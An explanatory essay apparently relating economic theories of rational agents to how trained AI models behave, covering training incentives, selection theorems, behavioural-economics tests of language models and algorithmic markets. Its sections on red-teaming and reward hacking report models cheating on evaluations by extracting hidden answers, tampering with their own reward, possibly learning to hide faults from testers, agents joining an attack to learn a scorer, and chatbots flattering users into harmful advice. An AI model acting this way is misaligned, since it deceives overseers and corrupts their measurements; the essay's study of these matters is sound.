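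The developers then make the model trade. Each item is worth 10. The model starts with A, pays 1 for each swap, and scores the value of the item it ends with minus what it has paid. It scores 7 if it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, and 10 if it keeps A, so training now discourages the cycle.

The loss in this example is a loss by the developers' standards, because the score determines what counts as a loss in training. Bales's fruit-swapping agent might have thought its threepence well spent, but a similar judgement by an AI in training would not change its score.

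A model could also stop losing points without becoming consistent. When every item is worth 10, a model can get the top score by never paying for a swap and may still have circular preferences when swaps are free. The people Cherry and his colleagues trained may likewise have learned only to distrust long shots. To rule this out, the developers could make A worth 10, B worth 12 and C worth 14. A model that takes C and stops would then score 13, one that never swaps would score 10, and one that completes the cycle would still score 7. If the developers varied the values enough in this way, the model would learn to rank the items as they do.

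Training can also fail to correct an error that lowers the model's score if the model makes that error on every attempt. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the average. If every attempt completes the cycle, they all score 7 and training favours none of them. A model that accepts each swap 99 per cent of the time has only a 14 per cent chance of refusing at least once in five attempts at the task.

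### Exploiters who report what they find

Developers employ red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and then train the model to resist the attacks that worked. Hostile users provide more examples after release. This pressure is weaker than arbitrage because an arbitrageur's profitable trades also correct the price, whereas a hostile user who finds a weakness has no reason to tell the developer. Red-teamers and hostile users also both look for ways to make a model do harm, so they may miss inconsistencies that are useless to an attacker.

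This pressure may also leave other faults uncorrected, such as flattery, which users are unlikely to complain about. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that larger models were harder to red-team after safety training but more inclined to flatter their users.

Training against the faults that testers find can also teach a model to hide them. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, raised this possibility after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had some fairly obvious bad tendencies, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning that the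 model writes out before answering, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

### A score is not quite a stake

The students in Nairobi knew about the bonus before they answered, so it could make them try harder. A model is scored after it has answered, and training then uses the score to change the model's weights. The size of the reward may not matter. The standard version of the training method that compares several attempts divides the scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying every score by 100 would leave the training unchanged.

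The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a model but need not become its goal. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model might end up with the goal of passing tests, the goal of writing programs that work, or habits that usually produce working programs. As long as the tests are sound, all three earn the same reward, so the developers can't tell them apart. They lead to different behaviour when a test is faulty and a broken program would pass.

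Hadfield and Koh have a similar concern, which weakens the comparison with the baker who paid £200 in rent. An observer could infer the baker's goal from her situation, but someone who knows how developers scored a model knows only what it had to do during training. Many different goals could have produced that behaviour.

Turner's objection does not rule out a model that pursues a high score, but it means that researchers have to test for this by observing what a model does when the score and the developers' intentions conflict.

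### Feedback on what a model tries

Training supplies feedback on short tasks faster than markets do. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, each training run scored only 3,000 replies, which was enough to change the way many of the models treated vulnerable users. A company that builds one factory every ten years would need 30,000 years to get feedback on as many decisions.

On very long tasks, an AI developer might do no better than the same company. If a model spends two weeks running a business, the developer gets one profit figure at the end, and that figure doesn't show which of the model's thousands of decisions were mistakes. Running many copies at once produces more figures, but each copy still takes two weeks. Some situations, such as a banking crisis, may never come up in training.

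Even fast feedback can't correct a model's mistaken estimate of a strategy's value if the model has stopped trying that strategy. Hadfield and Koh describe studies in which separate programs learned to charge high prices without any agreement between them. Abada and Lambin suggest that the programs had explored too little, and found that forcing them to explore more moved prices towards the competitive level. In simulations of share trading by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, chance losses could lead programs to stop trading aggressively. All of them then traded cautiously, and none learned that trading aggressively would have earned it more.

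An economist who saw only the prices might think that the programs were a rational cartel. That assumption would predict the prices correctly until someone changed how much the programs explored, which should make no difference to a cartel that already knew its best strategy. Hausman's advice to examine the mechanism behind the behaviour applies here, and it is easier to follow with a program than with a manager.

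### Release into a different environment

Bales points out that developers apply pressure to a model inside a training environment, so the model is most likely to resemble an expected utility maximiser in similar environments. Hadfield and Koh write that researchers still don't understand well how AI agents behave in complicated situations unlike those they were trained on.

Developers also usually stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. The pool players in headsets could correct their aim after every miss, but a released model can take account of a miss only if it has some record of it, for instance earlier in the same conversation. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents in this position. They have to work out from their own experience what kind of environment they are in, so whatever they know about it has to be in their memory.

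When market conditions change, firms that don't adapt eventually go bankrupt. Developers can retrain a model that fails after release, but only once they have noticed the failure and found a way to score it.

### What a capable agent must know

Wentworth, who made the prediction about chemicals in bacteria, has proposed using selection theorems to turn such pressures into forecasts. A selection theorem assumes that an environment favours agents that do well by some measure, then derives what those agents will be like. Sandroni's proof that only traders with correct beliefs survive is one example. Wentworth would like theorems about trained systems that also specify what form an agent's goals will take.

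He counts money-pump arguments as early selection theorems, but thinks their hidden assumptions are too strong for real agents, especially people. Many of the arguments assume, for example, that an agent has no memory. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences but avoids a sure loss by remembering which options it has turned down.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result from much weaker assumptions. They assume only that an agent is competent at a range of goals, meaning that its chance of success is never too far below the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the permitted shortfall is a tenth of that, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. They do not assume that it obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and they say that current AI agents don't.

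From this they derive that the agent must have learned a world model, an account of how likely each action is to lead to each result. Their proof has the agent choose between goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. An observer lets it choose whether to aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times. A competent robot picks "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, which reveals how often the door opens.

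The observer's estimate gets better as the agent copes with longer goals. If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is the permitted shortfall, then

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with a permitted shortfall of a tenth, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 1,000. The method also worked on agents that did not meet its assumptions. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

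They also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Similarly, the model with circular preferences did not need consistent ones when its developers rated each answer separately. Longer tasks require an agent to learn the probabilities in the first case and to have consistent preferences in the second.

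A forecaster can use the theorem to work out what a capable agent has to know, but has to supply the agent's goals separately. A robot that knows exactly how a door behaves might be guarding the house or burgling it. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

It also assumes that the agent can see the whole environment and that the environment's rules never change. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, from 2024, shows that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what, which is more than it needs to pursue new goals in a fixed world. For example, someone can use a barometer to predict storms without knowing whether the needle causes them, but she needs to know once somebody starts moving the needle by hand. A forecaster can therefore conclude that a model has this causal knowledge if it has performed well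 under many different conditions, but high scores on a fixed set of tasks are not enough.

### When models exploit the score

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score in a way that the scoring program's designers did not intend. Forecasters can use it to test whether scoring rules predict behaviour. The model exploits a flaw in the program much as an arbitrageur exploits a mispriced share. If developers notice and repair the flaw, the score becomes more accurate, as a share's price does after arbitrage, but the model may then exploit another flaw.

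METR found a great deal of such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task ruled out. By this definition, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates ability by the length of task a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A developer who chose between models by their test scores and overlooked the cheating could easily select for it.

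Anyone who expects agents to follow incentives could have predicted that some models would exploit faulty tests. But METR was testing the model, not training it, so cheating brought no reward at the time. If the habit came from earlier training, the incentives in that training were still affecting behaviour after they had gone, as past practice does. METR's post, which OpenAI had to approve before publication, does not identify the source of the habit. METR thinks the instructions and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, which one would not predict from the incentives alone.

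In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their most common reason for joining in was to learn how the test's scorer worked. This is evidence against reading Turner's objection as a claim that models will not care about scores. But agents can pursue a score as a step towards something else, as a student who wants to be a doctor tries to pass exams. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, so the origin of these motives is still an open question.

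### The same reward, different behaviour

Eshuijs and colleagues tested more directly how far a scoring rule determines what a model learns. They trained 11 language models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted to hear bad advice. In one case, an aspiring fashion model asked whether she should start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot told her to do so. When a cautious new parent asked about smoking, it suggested seeing a doctor and trying relaxation techniques.

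If only incentives mattered, more capable models should have been better at exploiting the users who wanted bad advice. This happened in two of the three settings. The rank correlation between a model's size and its harmful exploitation, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.81 when a general chatbot gave advice and 0.72 when it discussed politics. But when the chatbot played a therapist, the correlation was −0.84, so larger models tended to do less harm.

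In the therapy setting, a model could earn reward by pleasing the user in two ways: encouraging a bad habit, or being warmer and more personal while giving sound advice. Larger models tended to do the second. Eshuijs and colleagues changed one feature at a time and traced the difference between settings to details such as the role the chatbot was playing and how openly the prompt described the user's weaknesses. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, and another language model played the users, so the correlations may not hold for the systems companies now sell.

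The baker had a similar freedom once her rent fell to £150. Predicting how a model will use such freedom requires knowing what the model was already inclined to do. In this form of training, a model learns only from its own replies, so an exploit it rarely tries is unlikely to earn a reward. An earlier study used a method that collected 160 replies and trained on the 10 best and 10 worst, so a rare but harmful reply could have a large influence if it scored well.

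Training can also change behaviour that was never scored. Eshuijs and colleagues cite two studies that found this. In a 2024 study by Denison and others, models that learned easy ways to cheat went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to reward-hack in the company's real training environments also behaved worse in safety tests and in realistic tasks.

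How far the effects spread seems to vary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to reward-hack on programming tasks. None of their answers counted as misaligned on the study's main measure, but the training had strengthened a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associated with a "toxic persona" and caused some subtler bad behaviour.

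The rational-choice model gives an economist no reason to expect a trader who finds a loophole in the tax code to become crueller to his family, since he gains nothing by it. MacDiarmid and colleagues limited the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour with a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the undesirable behaviour. The model can earn the same reward for the same cheating, but it learns something different because the cheating now counts as following instructions.

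## What trained models do in economic tests and markets

Researchers can give language models the same questions that psychologists used to test whether people are rational. If capable agents come close to ideal rationality, models should make fewer of the mistakes people make as the models improve. In a broad comparison of models released between 2022 and 2024, the better models did make fewer of these mistakes on questions about probability and evidence, but on questions about risk and reward they more often chose as people do.

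### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tested a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one from each company. Each model answered each question 100 times, because its answers can vary. They counted an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory and the laws of probability, and as human-like if it was the mistake most people make.

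Six of the questions tested preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and the other ten tested beliefs for errors such as base-rate neglect. The table shows the number of questions on which most of a large model's 100 answers were of each type.

| Large model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
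| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models tended to do worse on belief questions, but their preferences were less human-like. Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

One preference question was a version of Tversky and Kahneman's imaginary windfall problem. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss, and they did so in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both cases in every run. All four large models always preferred known odds to unknown ones, the same ambiguity aversion that Condie's traders showed.

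"Rational" is a narrower label here than "coherent". On the windfall question, Bini and colleagues counted a model's answers as rational only if it chose the sure option both times. Gambling both times would also fit a utility function, that of someone who likes risk, but they would have classed it as "other".

The improvement in beliefs had limits in forecasting tasks. The models saw a chart of 40 numbers, each equal to a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random shock, and had to predict later numbers. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last number was 50, the best forecast for the next number is 10. Someone who thinks the fraction is 0.6 will say 30. People tend to overestimate the fraction, and so did the smaller models. The large models predicted the next number almost correctly, but they made the same mistake as people when forecasting five steps ahead.

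The trained models also made this error when forecasting the next number, after learning the general form of the formula. Neither the rational model nor the evidence about people predicted this result, because true information cannot make an ideal forecaster worse on average, and the same information had left people's forecasts unchanged.

### Copying the mistakes

Bini and colleagues suggest that large models have human preferences partly because developers train them on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. They also suggest that beliefs improve because more data and computing power help a model find the correct statistical answer, but they tested neither idea.

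Their attempts to correct the mistakes suggest another possible cause. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 per cent on preference questions and 3 per cent on belief questions. On three questions related to prospect theory, adding step-by-step instructions for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid those mistakes, cut rational answers by about 29 per cent.

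The models may have copied the behaviour in the summary despite the warning. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested for such copying with two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount explains that choice, so it is not evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen.

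In another version, people gave up money to get their favourite currency, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a sure sum in a single currency. They strongly favoured sure sums in the popular currency. As the sure sum shrank, copying people cost the models more money, and this preference weakened but did not disappear. The drop was clearest when the sure sum was worth half as much as the lottery.

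Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models research papers about loss aversion. One paper estimated that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their choices. This experiment is less convincing than the one with currencies, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may simply have been following instructions.

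Both sets of experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they don't show how a model acquires its mistakes in training. Researchers could study this by training otherwise identical models with and without human feedback, and with and without the literature on human biases.

A prompt can also change a model's apparent preferences without describing anyone's choices. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated that a small Qwen model weighed losses 1.54 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 2.25 times for people. They then told the model that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. They were looking for a difference between the sexes and found almost none, but the estimate fell to 0.80 under either name, meaning that the model gave losses less weight than gains. The utility function fitted these choices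 only moderately well, but a forecaster who had estimated it from the original prompt would have predicted the model's choices badly once the prompt gave it a name and sex.

The same study had another model, Gemma, play both roles in the ultimatum game. As the responder, Gemma accepted any positive offer, as a selfish and rational player would. But as the proposer, it offered 46 to 48 per cent of the money when the players had names, whereas a selfish player who expected the other to accept anything would offer as little as possible. People usually dislike getting less than the other player more than they dislike getting more. Gemma's choices implied the opposite, so neither selfish rationality nor the usual human pattern describes its play in both roles.

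### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Results from 2024 may not apply to newer models. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) includes one later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses ten scenarios for each of eight biases to test whether models respond to the details of a scenario or give a stock answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 88 per cent of the tests on loss aversion, but 18 per cent on anchoring and 15 per cent on representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Three other models, including GPT-4o, passed between 79 and 85 per cent of the tests on loss aversion, and 15 per cent or less on each of the other two biases.

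These low scores are surprising because the older Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered all ten of Bini and colleagues' belief questions correctly, including one on anchoring. The two studies measure different things, so their scores are not directly comparable. Bini and colleagues also took their questions from well-known research, so a model may have seen the answers many times in training. If so, its correct answers are weak evidence that it will avoid the same mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

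Overall scores can also hide such differences. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a high level of rationality overall, especially in larger models and in concrete situations. But its benchmark combines problems with correct answers and personality questionnaires, including one that measures how much someone enjoys thinking. A model can score well on that questionnaire by describing itself as thoughtful, regardless of how it chooses between gambles.

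Models may be improving faster at consistency than at calculation. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cedro and colleagues of everyday trade-offs, such as waiting longer for a discount, in which larger and more recent models had more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. But Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study in which almost all the models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. A model like that could have profit as its only goal and still set the baker's price wrongly. Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Mazeika and colleagues that found signs of utility functions emerging in language models, and work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences.

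### Teaching a model economics

Another approach is to train a model on economic problems and see whether it becomes more rational elsewhere. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes training a small model of about 7 billion weights in this way, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The model's score on 300 economic questions rose by 14.7 percentage points to 63 per cent. Most of the gain came from the worked examples, which had already raised the score to 59.7 per cent.

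The model also reached an equilibrium more often in strategic games that were not part of its training. The researchers concluded that it had learned principles of economic rationality that it could apply to new games. But part of their evidence is that it beat a model that had not been trained in long reasoning, so some of its advantage may have come from reasoning in general rather than from economics.

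This resembles the rationality spillover that Cherry and his colleagues looked for in people. The model may have learned only to look for an equilibrium, just as their participants may have learned only to distrust long shots. Looking for an equilibrium can lower a player's payoff when other players don't do the same, as in Fehr and Tyran's pricing game. Skill at games also doesn't show that a model would choose consistently between gambles or give the same answer when a question is reworded.

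### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Human anomalies are mistakes that most people make in the same direction. An AI model can also fail differently each time it tries a task. The difference matters because many arguments about catastrophic risk concern an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

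They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, which is bias squared plus variance. Suppose three AI agents run the baker's shop, where the best price is £3. The first always charges £4, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second charges £2 or £4 with equal probability. Its average price is right, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The third charges £3 or £4 with equal probability. Its bias squared and variance are both 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

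Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the economist's sense. An agent with circular preferences that pays for the same losing cycle of trades every time has an error-incoherence of 0, because it always fails in the same way.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance still accounted for a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as shorter ones.

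The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

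Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear and correct targets, and they expect bias to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing.

The 2026 study *Capable but Unreliable* supports the idea that agents often fail at random on long tasks. It compared repeated attempts by 11 families of models at tasks that require software tools. Successful attempts tended to use the tools in similar ways. When a model completed a task on some attempts but not others, the failed attempts gradually drifted away from that pattern. But models tended to take the same wrong path each time on tasks they always failed, so some failures were systematic.

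### Objections to the measure

The sharpest criticism came from the forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. In the baker's shop, an agent that charges £2.99 or £3.01 has the same score as one that charges £2 or £4. A very capable AI could therefore have a high score because it hardly ever fails. He also objected that a small model's bias in the imitation task came from lack of ability, so we can learn little from it about a capable model that pursues a different goal.

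Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that companies are trying to reduce their models' total error, not to change the mix of bias and variance, so the mix in today's models is evidence about the failures that will remain. He also thought that an AI whose rare failures were inconsistent would be safer than one that failed consistently, because its copies would not all work towards the same wrong outcome.

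They also disagreed about how model size affects consistency. RobertM said that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence supported the opposite conclusion. But one of those was the imitation task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. The evidence from language models answering real questions was mixed, so RobertM has the stronger case on this point.

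The result about longer reasoning is stronger, but it may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only a few answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

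Extending the trend to much longer tasks is also risky. Suppose an agent keeps a shop's accounts, and each day's entry is 10p too high on average, with a random error of about £1. After one day, variance makes up 99 per cent of the expected squared error in the total. After 100 days it makes up half, and after 1,000 days only 9 per cent, because the random errors partly cancel while the extra 10p keeps adding up. Variance can dominate the error on long tasks only if the random errors compound or something corrects the bias.

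Averaging a model's answers can remove much of their variance when there is time to collect several. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. If bias and variance contribute equally to a single answer's error, averaging 16 answers cuts variance's share from half to about 6 per cent. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

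### Prices that stay high

When programs interact in a market, their individual behaviour can produce results that nobody intended. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level in a repeated game. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

The theory of rational agents allows this outcome but does not single it out. Suppose two shops each earn £10 a day at a high price and £6 at the competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns £15 for one day, after which both charge the competitive price for ever. If d is how much a shop values £1 tomorrow compared with £1 today, then keeping the price high is better when

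10/(1 − d) > 15 + 6d/(1 − d)

which holds whenever d is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Two patient, rational shops can therefore keep prices high without any agreement. But they can also charge the competitive price every day, since neither could gain by raising its price alone. To predict which will happen, an economist needs to know how the programs learn, including how often they try other prices.

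The programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's share-trading simulations could not see each other's trades and had to infer them from price movements. They traded cautiously because of chance losses, not because of a calculation like the shops'. Anomalies in human behaviour did not help to predict this caution either, because the programs learned from their own trades and not from people.

### Agents that bargain and shop

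Language models that bargain have come closer to theory in some experiments. In the standard model, two people take turns making offers, and the more patient one gets a better deal because she loses less by waiting. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which language models' bargaining broadly matched the theory. A 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues found that some AI agents could get much better deals than others, whereas perfectly rational bargainers in the same position, with the same patience, would do equally well. A buyer or seller who uses a weaker agent may therefore lose money to someone with a better one.

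Sellers may also be able to exploit AI shoppers by changing how they present products. Reusens and colleagues cite research by Cherep, Maes and Singh which found that AI agents were more susceptible than people to nudges, changes in presentation that affect choices without restricting them. The rational model predicts that nudges hardly matter, while evidence from people predicts the direction of the effect but not its strength.

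AI shoppers also differ less from each other than people do. Reusens and colleagues describe work by Allouah and colleagues in which AI agents could concentrate their purchases on a few products, and a model update could substantially change which sellers gained. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes found that language models varied less than people in laboratory market experiments.

This lack of variety weakens Becker's argument that a market can show ordinary demand even if its shoppers are not rational. Suppose a thousand people want a loaf, and the most that each will pay is spread evenly between £1 and £3. If the price rises from £2 to £2.10, 50 of them stop buying. If they instead all send copies of one model that will pay up to £2.05, the same rise makes all thousand stop, even though each copy may be perfectly rational.

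Developers or users can restore some of this variety. Reusens and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation in which Li and colleagues gave language models different occupations and incomes. The simulated households behaved differently from one another, and their combined spending followed patterns found in real economies.
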